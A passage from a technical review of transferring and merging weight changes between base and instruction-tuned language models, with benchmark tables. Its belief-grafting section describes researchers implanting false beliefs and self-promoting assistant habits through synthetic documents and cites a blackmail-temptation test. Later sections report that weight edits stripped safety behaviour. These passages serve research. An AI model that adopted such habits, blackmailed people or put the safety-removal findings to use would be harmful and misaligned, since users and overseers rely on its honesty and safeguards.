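| Base plus chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Base, fine-tuned, plus chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% |

This is one of the few experiments to compare training from both starting points with a transfer, and the transfer did best. Its main problem was the language of the replies. When Huang and colleagues added the vector to another Chinese version of Llama, only 21% of its replies to the safety prompts were in Chinese, and most of the rest were in English. With half the vector, the model replied in Chinese again, but the share of unsafe replies about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. A version first trained on Chinese prompts and answers always replied in Chinese with half the vector,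 and only 1.5% of its replies were unsafe.

Fleshman and Van Durme turned this scaling into part of the method. In the notation above, their model is

W = W_B + α(W_B⁺ − W_B) + β(W_I − W_B)

Setting α and β both to 1 gives plain transfer. The RE-Adapt paper found 0.5 for both a reliable choice, which would make the example weight 0.50 − 0.015 + 0.01 = 0.495. In its experiments, base models were trained on the raw text of 2020 news articles. Replies to questions about the news were then scored by how much of the reference answer they contained. With Llama 3 8B, the tuned base scored 12, the instruct model 33, the directly tuned instruct model 38 and RE-Adapt 46. RE-Adapt's lead over direct tuning was only 2 points with Gemma and 1 point with Mistral. The tuned base had trained only on raw text, so its low score is weak evidence about training on labelled data.

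On general questions, tuning Llama 3 directly on news articles lowered its score from 46 to 39, while RE-Adapt raised it to 52. The gain is surprising because the questions were unrelated to the news. Fleshman and Van Durme found that Llama 3 also improved on these questions when they scaled down its post-training difference without any new training. Some of RE-Adapt's lead therefore comes from weakening the post-training rather than from the transfer.

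### Turning post-training down

*Improving Instruct Models for Free* tests this scaling, known as partial adaptation, on 18 models. The researchers gave each model 21 language tasks with worked examples in the prompt and varied the strength of post-training in steps of one eighth. The best strength was always below 1 and often a little over one half.

The gains came with worse answers to open-ended requests. At half strength, Llama 3 8B scored 61.9 on the tasks, against 58.3 at full strength, but its win rate against a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval, which tests such requests, fell by almost 16 points. Llama 3.3 70B gained 1.4 points on the tasks and lost only 0.9 in win rate. A deployer whose model extracts names from contracts might accept the loss even with the smaller model, but one who runs a help desk probably would not.

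Scaling the task change seems to matter less. Wu and colleagues multiplied the change they transferred to Llama 3.1 8B by factors from 0.1 to 2. The model's average mathematics score was 56.2 without the change, between 59.0 and 59.9 for every factor from 0.5 to 1.5, and 57.9 at 2.

### Moving a change to another release

New versions of open models appear every few months, and a deployer would rather not train again for each. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) added the weight difference between Llama 3.0 8B Instruct and its base to the Llama 3.1 8B base. This raised the base's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, from 36.4 to 83.3, above the 80.5 of Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct. On the MATH competition problems, the combined model scored only 29.9, close to Llama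 3.0 Instruct's 28.8 and far below Llama 3.1 Instruct's 50.3, so the limits of the older post-training seem to have carried over.

Lin and colleagues also moved specializations from one model release to the next. They tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on 16,700 Turkish examples, which raised its score on Turkish exam questions from 30.8 to 43.2. Adding the resulting change in weights to Llama 3.1 Instruct raised that model's score from 27.7 to 43.2 without further training. The same procedure raised the score in Malagasy by 4.7 points but lowered it by 0.7 in Sinhala, where Llama 3.1 Instruct already scored higher than the tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct.

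Their most useful experiment shows a case where adding the change fails. They took five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, three from the main stage and two from the later stage on selected data. They tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each resulting change in weights to the other four checkpoints. The last checkpoint scored 65.5 on GSM8K before tuning and 75.5 after. With the change from the checkpoint just before it, it scored 77.1 instead, and with the change from the end of the main stage, it scored 70.3. With the changes from the two earliest checkpoints, its score fell to 19.6 and 17.3.

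Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the loss stays low all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because it is the same in both directions, yet the third checkpoint's change raised the fourth by 4 points while the fourth's change lowered the third by 2. Perhaps the fourth had already learned so much mathematics in the later stage that fine-tuning it produced a less useful change. Adding the earliest change to the last checkpoint worked badly, but further tuning raised the score from 19.6 to 78.6, higher than tuning alone had achieved.

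There is far less training between a base model and its instruct version than between the first and last of these checkpoints, so transferring a change from the base to the instruct model should be safer. Each transfer still needs to be tested, as results on Qwen models show.

### GIFT: letting the instruct model weight the examples

In plain transfer, the instruct model plays no part until training is over. Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, involve it earlier. Before training, they run the instruct model over every example answer and record the probability qₜ it gives to each token. The base then trains with the loss

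L = − Σₜ qₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability from the base and its LoRA addition. Suppose an answer contains the digit "7", with a probability of 0.9 under the instruct model and 0.5 under the base, and the word "Hence", with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04. In ordinary training their losses are 0.69 and 3.22, so "Hence" makes up 82% of the total. After weighting, the losses are 0.62 and 0.06, and its share falls to 9%. Training now concentrates on the digit and mostly ignores a turn of phrase that the instruct model would hardly ever use.

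Ruan and colleagues measured this shift on more than 500,000 tokens of mathematics answers. Tokens with low probability under the instruct model accounted for 80% of the loss in ordinary training and 30% with the weights. The step takes about two minutes for 2,000 examples on one consumer graphics card. But facts the instruct model doesn't know will also have low probability, so the method may be least effective at teaching them. That would matter to a company with private product data, a case the experiments did not cover.

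Training used either 2,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions or 10,000 medical multiple-choice questions, with the same LoRA settings throughout. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem, and on three medical benchmarks.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, maths | Llama 3.2 3B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | DeepSeek-Math 7B, maths | Llama 3.1 8B, medicine |
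|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct as released | 16.8 | 16.5 | 41.3 | 16.8 | 62.6 |
| Direct SFT of instruct | 8.9 | 8.4 | 21.2 | 12.2 | 57.3 |
| Plain transfer | 18.0 | 16.7 | 38.0 | 17.4 | 65.1 |
| RE-Adapt, both factors 0.5 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 63.1 |
| RE-Adapt, low-rank version | 7.5 | 3.6 | 34.2 | 12.7 | 62.4 |
| GIFT | 22.0 | 19.5 | 42.9 | 19.7 | 68.8 |

GIFT ranked first in every column. Direct SFT nearly halved Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics score, but the test conditions put this method at a disadvantage. Every method used the same learning rate, and the researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which they say amplifies the damage from direct SFT.

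In mathematics, plain transfer helped three of the models but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score to 38.0, from 41.3 for the untouched instruct model. Plain transfer also scored below the instruct model at all six Qwen2.5 sizes tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and on Qwen3-8B. Yet Wu and colleagues found that it improved Qwen3-8B, even after training on mathematics. The two teams used different example answers and training settings, so whether plain transfer helps or hurts apparently depends on such details. GIFT improved on the instruct model at every size, but its gain shrank from 3.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.6 at 32 billion.

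In medicine, plain transfer's overall gain came entirely from MedQA, where the score rose from 55.2 to 65.6. Scores fell slightly on the other two tests, including MedMCQA, even though the training data came from the same collection. GIFT raised all three scores.

Much of GIFT's advantage over plain transfer comes from weighting the tokens, even when the weights don't come from the instruct model. When Ruan and colleagues took the token weights from the base model instead, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.0, which is 3.0 points above plain transfer, compared with 4.9 points for GIFT. They did not train the instruct model directly with the weighted loss, so it is unclear whether the method needs the base model.

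They also checked two general abilities after the mathematics training, broad knowledge with MMLU and instruction-following with IFEval.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct as released | 68.7 | 71.2 | 63.2 | 73.8 |
| Plain transfer | 68.6 | 71.9 | 63.7 | 73.6 |
| GIFT | 68.8 | 72.1 | 63.7 | 74.7 |

Neither method did any visible harm. But the table has no row for direct SFT, so the scores can't show whether transfer preserves more than direct tuning.

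The larger gap is that no arm deploys the tuned base. A hospital with 10,000 labelled questions could tune the base and use it directly, but these tables don't show what it would lose by doing so. Where other teams included a tuned base, transfer beat it. This happened in the Chinese and news experiments and in a small medical comparison by Wu and colleagues on Llama 3.2 1B, where transfer averaged 34.9, ahead of both directly tuned models. None of these experiments covers a recent, larger base with plenty of labelled examples for a single task, where a tuned base would be most likely to beat transfer.

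### Grafting beliefs from documents

Safety researchers sometimes give a model a false belief to study how it behaves. They write synthetic documents, such as news articles and company messages, that treat the belief as true, and train the model on them by next-token prediction. This training works like continued pretraining, so the results also matter to deployers who want a model to learn from documents.

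Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, published in October, compared two ways of doing this. One trains the instruct model directly on the documents. The other, which they call grafting, transfers weights from the base. Besides testing the belief itself, they looked for side effects. They measured how much more probability a model assigned to the existence of real things, such as penicillin, than to that of made-up things the documents never mentioned. They also had it choose between pairs of items and scored its decisiveness from 0 (random choices) to 100 (completely firm preferences). The table shows averages over five false claims on Qwen3-14B.

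| Model | Belief in the false claims | Capability | Gap between real and made-up | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct as released | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Direct training | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Direct training, stopped early | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

In the third row, Nutter and colleagues stopped direct training once the belief was about as strong as in the grafted model. Most of the damage from direct training had already occurred by then, so weaker learning alone doesn't explain why grafting did less damage.

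The same pattern appeared with documents about an invented AI company whose assistant had an odd habit, such as promoting itself. After direct training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, compared with 18% after grafting and 3% for the released model. The method also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, though that test covered only one habit and one training run.

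An experiment with Olmo 3 32B suggests that the training has to happen before any post-training, even SFT. Separate LoRA adapters were trained on four checkpoints, taken before post-training, after SFT, after DPO and at the end of post-training, and each was then added to the final Instruct model. Only the adapter from before post-training left decisiveness intact, at 63.4 compared with 61.3 for the released model. The others lowered it to between 32 and 44.

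Nutter and colleagues also found that grafting worked much better than direct training, but not as well as post-training the base after it had learned the change. They trained the Qwen3-14B base on one set of documents and then post-trained it themselves on 200,000 examples. This model scored 92% on GSM8K and hardly confused made-up things with real ones. Their grafted version scored 65% and confused them noticeably more, while direct training lowered the GSM8K score to 3%.

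Sometimes a change works better when it is added after post-training than when the model learns it beforehand. Before post-training, another team had trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents describing good values. In a test scenario that tempts a model to commit blackmail, the finished model did so in 32.5% of runs, compared with 45% for a version without those documents. When Nutter and colleagues added the change from the documents after post-training, the rate was 0.2%. Later training can weaken what a model learned earlier, and adding the change last avoids this.

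Grafting transferred two things poorly, the first of which was behaviour. Grafted models showed at least as firm a belief in the invented company as directly trained ones, but they showed its assistant's habits less. On Llama 3.3 70B, the habit score was 42.5 after grafting and 74.6 after direct training, compared with 27.2 for the released model. A second round of training, on conversations, closed most of that gap.

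The second was training on conversations in the chat format. Nutter and colleagues used examples of bad medical advice, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions as well. Direct training produced such answers 15% of the time and grafting 0.13%. Grafting reached a similar rate, 15.8%, only when they multiplied the grafted change by 3. They attribute the weak transfer to the mismatch between the weights that learned the change and the weights that received it, and report the same weakness with other chat data. Wu and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues did move useful skills with prompts and answers at normal strength, so the weakness isn't universal. The instruct model's own training against harmful answers may have weakened this change's effect. Nutter and colleagues also tested only eight unrelated questions, so their results don't show whether the bad medical advice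 itself transferred.

### Requirements and missing tests

Weight transfer needs base and instruction-tuned checkpoints of the same size and architecture, which rules out Qwen3-32B and, as Wu and colleagues note, Qwen3-Next. The vocabularies must also match. Huang and colleagues had to leave out the layers that read and write tokens when working with Breeze, a Mistral model with added Chinese tokens.

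Few teams check whether the behaviors a deployer would most want to keep survive the transfer. *Chat Vector* does report unsafe-reply rates, but they come from a 2023 model and an automatic judge. Nutter and colleagues ran XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that look similar, but they left it out of their headline capability score. Wu, Lin and Ruan and their colleagues concentrated on accuracy and instruction-following. No team lists a test of whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Including the full post-training difference in the sum does not guarantee the intended behavior, since the Chinese model that answered in English also included it.

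## Which start suits training on large amounts of domain text?

Deployers with few labelled examples but a great deal of text, such as decades of court decisions or repair manuals, can use all of that text in continued pretraining. They usually train the base checkpoint on it and then redo instruction tuning, because training on raw text weakens assistant behaviour more than training on labelled dialogues does. A few recent projects instead start from the instruction-tuned checkpoint and then restore the assistant behaviour that was lost.

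### Why raw text does more damage

Training an instruct model on enough domain text, such as repair manuals, moves it back towards the behaviour of a base model. This text contains no user requests or replies, so it trains the model to continue documents instead of answering. In a document, for example, one exam question is often followed by another. Even mediocre labelled dialogues still train the model to answer a request and then stop, though they may worsen its style or lower its mathematics scores.

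Training on domain text also tends to move the weights further than training on labelled examples. In *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, Kumar, Amin and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on text about car repair for 5,789 steps and then on labelled examples for 2,130 steps. The learning rate was ten times as high in the text stage. The number of steps multiplied by the learning rate is a crude measure of how far the weights can move, and it was 27 times as large for the text stage.

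A deployer who starts from a base checkpoint can do instruction tuning last, so that no later training weakens it, but has to do that tuning themselves. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta used 10 million human-annotated examples for the instruct version of Llama 3 and has not published them. The deployer will usually have to work with a much smaller public dataset.

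### The same news articles for both starts

In October 2024, Jindal and colleagues at Samsung Research tested both starting points on the same text. They collected about 2 million news articles from December 2023 to September 2024, chosen to be new to the models, and trained the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 8B on up to a billion tokens of them. They then added the difference between Meta's original instruct and base weights to the newly trained base model, instead of redoing instruction tuning. They call this difference the instruction residual. Huang and colleagues had earlier used the same method with their chat vector.

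In the table, IFEval is the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction under strict scoring. The average covers all 16 scores from nine general benchmarks.

| Llama 3 8B | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct as released | 35.3 | 63.8 | 75.1 | 62.9 |
| Instruct, 100 million tokens | 29.2 | 66.0 | 69.2 | 60.3 |
| Instruct, 1 billion tokens | 22.6 | 65.5 | 68.0 | 58.0 |
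| Base as released | 9.1 | 62.1 | 49.6 | 51.6 |
| Base, 1 billion tokens | 9.8 | 63.6 | 47.1 | 51.4 |
| Base, 1 billion tokens, plus residual | 37.5 | 67.5 | 73.2 | 63.1 |

After training on a billion tokens of news, the instruct model's IFEval score fell by more than a third. Its MMLU score rose slightly, so it apparently kept its general knowledge but became worse at following instructions. The base model's scores barely changed, and with the residual its average was slightly higher than the released instruct model's.

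The residual didn't fully restore the instruct model's performance. Under a stricter scoring of GSM8K, which accepts only answers in the expected form, the released instruct model scored 75.0, the instruct model trained directly on the news scored 55.4, and the base with the residual scored 49.5. The model with the residual often reached the right number but wrote it in the wrong form.

The IFEval scores from Jindal and colleagues are also strangely low. They got 35.5 for Llama 3.1 Instruct, or 54.8 with their most lenient scoring, whereas Lin and colleagues measured 80.5 for the same model. Jindal and colleagues may have tested without the chat template. If so, their scores measure how well the models follow instructions outside their usual format, and the loss in an ordinary chat could be smaller.

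A bigger omission is that none of the benchmarks covers the news. The experiment compares what the two starting points lost, but not how much they learned from the articles. The same problem affects a further test on DocChat, a model that Cerebras had built from the Llama 3 base to answer questions about documents. Adding the Llama 3 residual raised its strict IFEval score from 20.9 to 32.9 and its GSM8K score from 57.1 to 78.5, but it is unknown whether DocChat could still answer questions about documents afterwards.

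Small models gained much less. When Jindal and colleagues added the residual from Qwen2.5 1.5B to the Qwen2 base of the same size, the average score rose only from 48.1 to 48.5, while Qwen2's own instruct version scored 49.7. Transferring a residual between releases is harder than returning it to its own base, but it worked well between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

### Car-repair text and car-repair questions

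Kumar and colleagues at Hitachi tested domain knowledge. They wanted a model small enough to run on a customer's own machines and help technicians find faults, so they started from the Llama 3.2 3B base. They collected 206 million tokens of text by searching the web for phrases from technical manuals. For the labelled stage, they generated about 20,000 automotive examples with GPT-4o and mixed them with 52,000 general ones from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The test had 876 four-option questions from practice material for a mechanics' certification exam.

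| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instruct as released | 36.53 |
| Base, general examples | 30.71 |
| Base, domain text, general examples | 37.79 |
| Base, domain and general examples | 38.24 |
| Base, domain text, domain and general examples | 44.41 |
| The same, plus preference training | 45.32 |

The first two rows show roughly what a deployer loses by replacing the developer's post-training with a small public dataset. The base model trained on general examples alone scored almost 6 points below Meta's instruct model. Adding either domain text or domain examples made up for that loss, and adding both put the model 8 points ahead.

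Training on both the text and the domain examples gained slightly less than the sum of their separate gains, so the results don't support Kumar and colleagues' claim that the two work synergistically. Starting from 30.71, the text alone added 7.08 points and the examples alone added 7.53. Together these gains would bring the score to 45.32, but the combined model scored 44.41. The gain from preference training is only eight questions, which could easily be chance.

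After training on the text but before training on any examples, the model scored 23.5, lower than the untouched base model's 27.1. It had answered C to 868 of the 876 questions. C was correct for 205 of them, so always answering C would have scored about the same. But the model must have learned something from the text, because training on the same examples produced a much better model with the text stage than without it. A deployer who tested the model between the two stages would have wrongly concluded that the text was useless.

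No one trained the instruct model on the same material, so the experiment doesn't show which start is better. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct might also have reached 44 with the 20,000 automotive examples. Some of the gain may also come from another model's knowledge, because Gemma 2 27B added its own details when it expanded the web pages. That step took about 5,400 GPU-hours, compared with 118 for training on the text and 47 for training on the examples. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 46.92 with no car-repair training at all, so a deployer with room for a larger model would have spent less by using one.

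### Thomson: starting from the finished model

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax databases and owns the Reuters news agency, took the opposite route. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model the company released in August 2026 and built from Qwen3.5-397B, an already post-trained model, to keep the abilities Alibaba had trained into it. That post-training had made Qwen competent at reasoning and using tools, and few organisations could reproduce it, so the case for redoing it on a base model is weaker than it was with Llama 3.

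The work went through five steps. The GPU-hours for reinforcement learning include the machines that ran the judge models.

| Step | Purpose | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Value realignment | Change answers on contested political topics | 210 |
| Continued pretraining | Teach law, tax and news | 36,300 |
| Merging | Recover general abilities | Very few |
| Preference training | Prepare the model for reinforcement learning | 1,000 |
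| Reinforcement learning | Improve research, drafting and citation | 50,500 |

Value realignment produced a model called Snowdon. The team found a direction in the model's internal activations that separated politically sensitive prompts from neutral ones and edited the weights to remove it. They then used preference training with answers that matched a publicly written statement of values.

Snowdon then trained on 200 billion tokens that the team selected from more than 19 trillion. About a third came from curated documents, including Thomson Reuters' own, a third was synthetic text based on those documents, and a third was general material such as web text, mathematics and code, included to limit forgetting. The team left out a separate SFT stage because in their trials it quickly damaged general abilities, even when the examples covered many subjects. Preference training did less harm,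 and they added an SFT term to its loss for tasks with one clearly correct answer or format.

Chen and colleagues put the GPU cost of the final training run at less than $450,000. The whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, experts, outside partners and experiments, though they expect to reuse much of that work. They never had more than 368 GPUs at once. A company that copied the recipe would pay more than the GPU cost of the final run, because it would have to find its own data mix and settings.

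### Training hard and merging back

The team first tried to protect Qwen's abilities by using LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter runs. Each reduced the damage but weakened the domain learning by about as much. After post-training, none of the resulting models did better on domain or general tasks than a model trained without the domain text.

Merging worked better. In its simplest form, linear merging, it takes a weighted average of the weights before and after continued pretraining:

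W = (1 − c) W_before + c W_after

With c = 0.3, a weight that moved from 0.52 to 0.62 ends up at 0.55. Chen and colleagues tried four learning rates, from 0.000002 to 0.00002, and four amounts of text, from 20 to 200 billion tokens. They merged the resulting weights with the old ones, with the new weights' share ranging from 10% to 100%, then gave each merged model the same amount of post-training. They define a run's strength as its learning rate times its number of tokens, so the strongest run was 100 times as strong as the weakest.

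The best models came from strong training runs, with only a small share of the new weights merged in. They beat the gently trained models on both domain and general tasks, and with a strong enough run they also beat the model that had seen no domain text. Surprisingly, scaling down a large change evidently has a different effect from making a small one, perhaps because a model learns different things in a long run than in a short one.

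The formula can also be written as W_before + c (W_after − W_before), which closely resembles the instruction residual. In both cases, the deployer trains on text and adds the resulting weight change to a model that already has its post-training. With the residual, the deployer trains the base model and adds the whole change, while with merging, they train the instruct model and add only a fraction c of the change.

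Jindal and colleagues did not merge their instruct model back after training it on the news, so its poor result is weak evidence about the Thomson route. Chen and colleagues used both base and post-trained models while choosing their text, and found that the same kinds of data helped both once they had merged the post-trained ones. But they compared data mixes and didn't report which start gave the better final model. Nutter and colleagues' experiments on false beliefs favour the base, since changes learned there had fewer side effects. However, they added the changes from later checkpoints at full strength, and a smaller share might have done less harm.

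### Other ways to merge

Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, moves along an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. If φ is the angle between them, the merged weights are

W = [sin((1 − c)φ) W₁ + sin(cφ) W₂] / sin φ

SLERP keeps the merged weights from shrinking. If two sets of weights have equal length and are at a right angle, their ordinary average has only 71% of that length, while SLERP keeps all of it. But checkpoints of the same model usually point in almost the same direction. At an angle of 5 degrees, the ordinary average loses only about a thousandth of the length, so the choice of method should matter little.

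TIES is meant for combining several fine-tuned versions of one model. It discards the smallest changes in each version, picks the sign with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. If three versions changed a weight by +0.03, +0.01 and −0.02, the positive changes add up to more, so TIES drops the negative one and applies +0.02. A plain average would apply less than +0.01. Merging back only one domain-trained model creates no such conflicts between signs.

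*Soro* (Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tajik chatbot for schools in Tajikistan, in sizes of 12 and 27 billion parameters. The team started from Gemma 3 and trained on 1.9 billion tokens of Tajik text with LoRA, then on 40,000 examples written in the style of a teacher. Finally, they merged the result with the original Gemma 3 to recover general abilities that training had weakened, and chose linear merging because the models were so similar. Thomson's merge, in contrast, came before post-training, which could repair whatever the merge had missed.

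Soro also gives a better idea of how much computing a small organisation would need for such a project. For the larger model, the text stage took about two days on eight GPUs, and instruction tuning took 16 hours on one. The team used a LoRA rank of 64 for the text stage and 32 for instruction tuning, reasoning that a model needs more capacity to learn a language than to learn a way of answering.

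### What Thomson gained and lost

The table compares the original Qwen model with Snowdon and the finished Thomson model, all with reasoning switched on.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tasks, average | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Harvey legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Bar exam questions | 86.8 | 88.0 | 90.8 |
| Tax tasks, average | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
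| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Adversarial safety | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |

Thomson improved clearly on legal and tax work. It averaged 78.5 across all the benchmarks except adversarial safety, up from Qwen's 73.0 and one point behind Claude Opus 4.8. It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from the domain text. The largest legal gain was on the Harvey benchmark, which uses long assignments with documents and tools, and Thomson's reinforcement learning included similar assignments. On LegalBench, a collection of shorter legal reasoning tasks, Thomson scored 82.3 and Snowdon 82.8, so the training after value realignment did not raise the score.

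Chen and colleagues report mild forgetting only in coding. Three of the four points lost were already gone in Snowdon, before the model had seen any domain text. Most of the loss comes from Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, where the score fell from 54.0 to 48.3. That drop is about five tasks and could partly be chance. The score on SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 real software problems, fell only from 33.8 to 33.2.

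The table also shows that factuality fell by 2.5 points and that a robustness score combining two legal tests fell from 66.7 to 60.3. Chen and colleagues don't describe this loss as forgetting. Thomson did better than Qwen on the test that checks whether a model notices that a question lacks necessary facts. It must therefore have done worse on the other, where a user tells the model to rely on a court decision that a later one has overruled. For a law firm, this could matter more than a few points in coding. Snowdon had again fallen furthest, to 42.2, and later training recovered much of the loss.

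The adversarial safety test has 11,167 prompts, including attempts to obtain harmful content, extract private data or make the model state falsehoods. Snowdon scored 17 points below Qwen. On a narrower test of refusing unsafe requests, the team had measured a loss of only 0.8 points from realignment, so a small refusal test can miss most of the damage. Thomson regained nearly all of the 17 points. The merge can't explain the recovery, because the team merged with Snowdon itself. It more likely came from the safety examples in preference training and the safety rewards in reinforcement learning. An AI judge graded all the answers, and the team did not check its grades against human ones.

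Although the team started from a finished model, a weight edit and a short round of preference training (210 GPU-hours) removed much of its safety behaviour, and they had to restore it with further training.

### Style settles before knowledge

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, a German study from November 2026, gives a possible reason why Thomson's long runs beat short ones. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues trained eight Qwen instruct models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on German medical web pages from a 9.5-billion-token collection. They saved 18 checkpoints per model and used SLERP to merge each one with the original instruct model before testing it.

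They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. To measure the quality of free-form answers, they had GPT-5-mini compare each checkpoint's replies to 216 medical prompts with those of the original model. They then fitted a curve that rises quickly and levels off to each series of scores, and calculated how much text a model needed to reach 90% of its total gain.

| Measure | Median text for 90% of the gain | Models with a usable curve |
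|---|---|---|
| Judge's preference | 1.7 billion tokens | 8 of 8 |
| Change in word choice | 1.9 billion tokens | 5 of 8 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 3.5 billion tokens | 6 of 8 |

The judge's scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while its scores for factuality kept rising until the end. Word choice, measured without the judge by comparing how often the trained and original models use each token, settled at about the same time as the judge's preference. The models therefore seem to have learned the style of German medical texts well before they learned most of the medical content.

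If the curves have the usual exponential form, a model that needs 3.5 billion tokens to reach 90% of its full knowledge gain reaches about two thirds of the full gain after 1.7 billion. A hospital that stopped training once the judge's scores levelled off would miss the remaining third and might not notice, because the answers would already sound professional.

The evidence for the difference in timing is weak. Preference settled before knowledge in five of the six models with usable curves for both (p = 0.06, just above the conventional limit of 0.05). With only six models, this test could not have given a p-value below 0.03 even if all of them had agreed. The estimates for individual models are also very uncertain, and Doll and colleagues call the difference a consistent tendency.

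If the pattern holds for larger models, it would help explain the merging results. A short run would mostly teach a model how the documents are written, which an assistant doesn't need, and a long run would add more of their content. Scaling down the change from a long run would then keep some of the knowledge without too much of the style. Neither team tested this, and Thomson is about 50 times as large as the largest model in the German study.

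The gains were modest given the amount of training text. After training, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored slightly below its original on the knowledge questions, and Qwen3 8B scored slightly below its original in the judge's preference. On HealthBench, which uses scoring criteria written by doctors, only two of the eight models improved. Training raised Qwen2.5 7B's preference score against the original 14B model from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 would be a tie. Doll and colleagues saw no severe forgetting on general benchmarks, but they tested only merged models, so it is unclear how much forgetting the merge had to repair. They did not train any base checkpoints or test refusals.

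### Repair through the model's own answers

Merging takes almost no compute, but it loses part of what the model learned. More post-training can also restore lost abilities, though Chen and colleagues point out that it takes more compute when the damage is greater. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines described on-policy distillation, a form of post-training that takes less compute, and used it to restore instruction-following in a model that had been trained on domain documents.

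The method uses the original instruct model as a teacher. The domain-trained model, the student, writes its own answers to ordinary requests. The teacher then reads each answer and gives the probability it would have assigned to every token at that point. Training lowers the average of

log p_student(yₜ) − log p_teacher(yₜ)

over the tokens the student wrote. Suppose the student finishes an answer and then begins a new exam question, a habit it picked up from textbooks. If it gave the first token of that question a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the difference is 6.4, and training pushes the student strongly away from that token. Where the two models agree, the difference is zero and little changes.

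SFT on outside answers would also teach the student to stop in the right place, but would make it imitate someone else's wording throughout. On-policy distillation corrects only the student's own mistakes, and the deployer needs prompts but no written answers. General requests are safer prompts than questions about the domain text, because the teacher was not trained on that text and its corrections would probably undo some of what the student learned from it.

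The same repair should be possible after training a base model on domain text, with the official instruct model as the teacher. But the student learns only from answers it generates itself, so a base model that produces rambling answers would need some ordinary instruction tuning before the teacher's corrections could help much.

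## What happens to refusals of harmful requests?

Training an instruct model on harmless data usually makes it answer more harmful requests, sometimes far more. Some recent base checkpoints refuse surprisingly often. With either kind of checkpoint, deployers need to measure which refusals remain after tuning, and they often have to add some.

### What each checkpoint refuses before tuning

Some base models refuse harmful requests even without post-training, which researchers long assumed was the only stage where models learn to refuse. The 2024 post *Base LLMs refuse too* tested three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. A program counted replies as refusals if they opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm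 sorry", so it probably missed some of the base models' refusals that were worded less conventionally.

Base models can learn to refuse from ordinary web text, ChatGPT transcripts posted online, or instruction data mixed into pretraining. LLaMA 1 predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the harmful requests, though often with replies that it didn't understand or didn't know how. Pythia 12B, another older base model, refused only 13% when the prompt was laid out as a simple dialogue. It refused all of them, often with similarly clumsy replies, when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, so its refusals depend too much on the prompt's opening to be a good safeguard.

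Newer base models vary widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), Qwen's base model refused 97.5% of 200 direct harmful requests, LLaMA's 47.5% and Ministral's 29.5%. Instruction tuning raised all three rates. Instruct models differ too. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of harmful requests, so a deployer can't assume that an instruct model will refuse many of them.

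*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reports scores for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B on the same 15 benchmarks. The table shows averages out of 100, with the base scores calculated from the published differences. The harmless requests are ones that sound risky.

| Llama 3.2 1B | Harmful requests declined | Cyberattack requests declined | Harmless requests answered | Knowledge and reasoning |
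|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 |
| Base | 38.3 | 26.5 | 30.9 | 3.4 |

The base model declined far fewer harmful requests, especially those about cyberattacks. It scored only 3.4 on knowledge, so many of its replies were probably unusable, which makes its other scores harder to interpret.

### How harmless data weaken refusals

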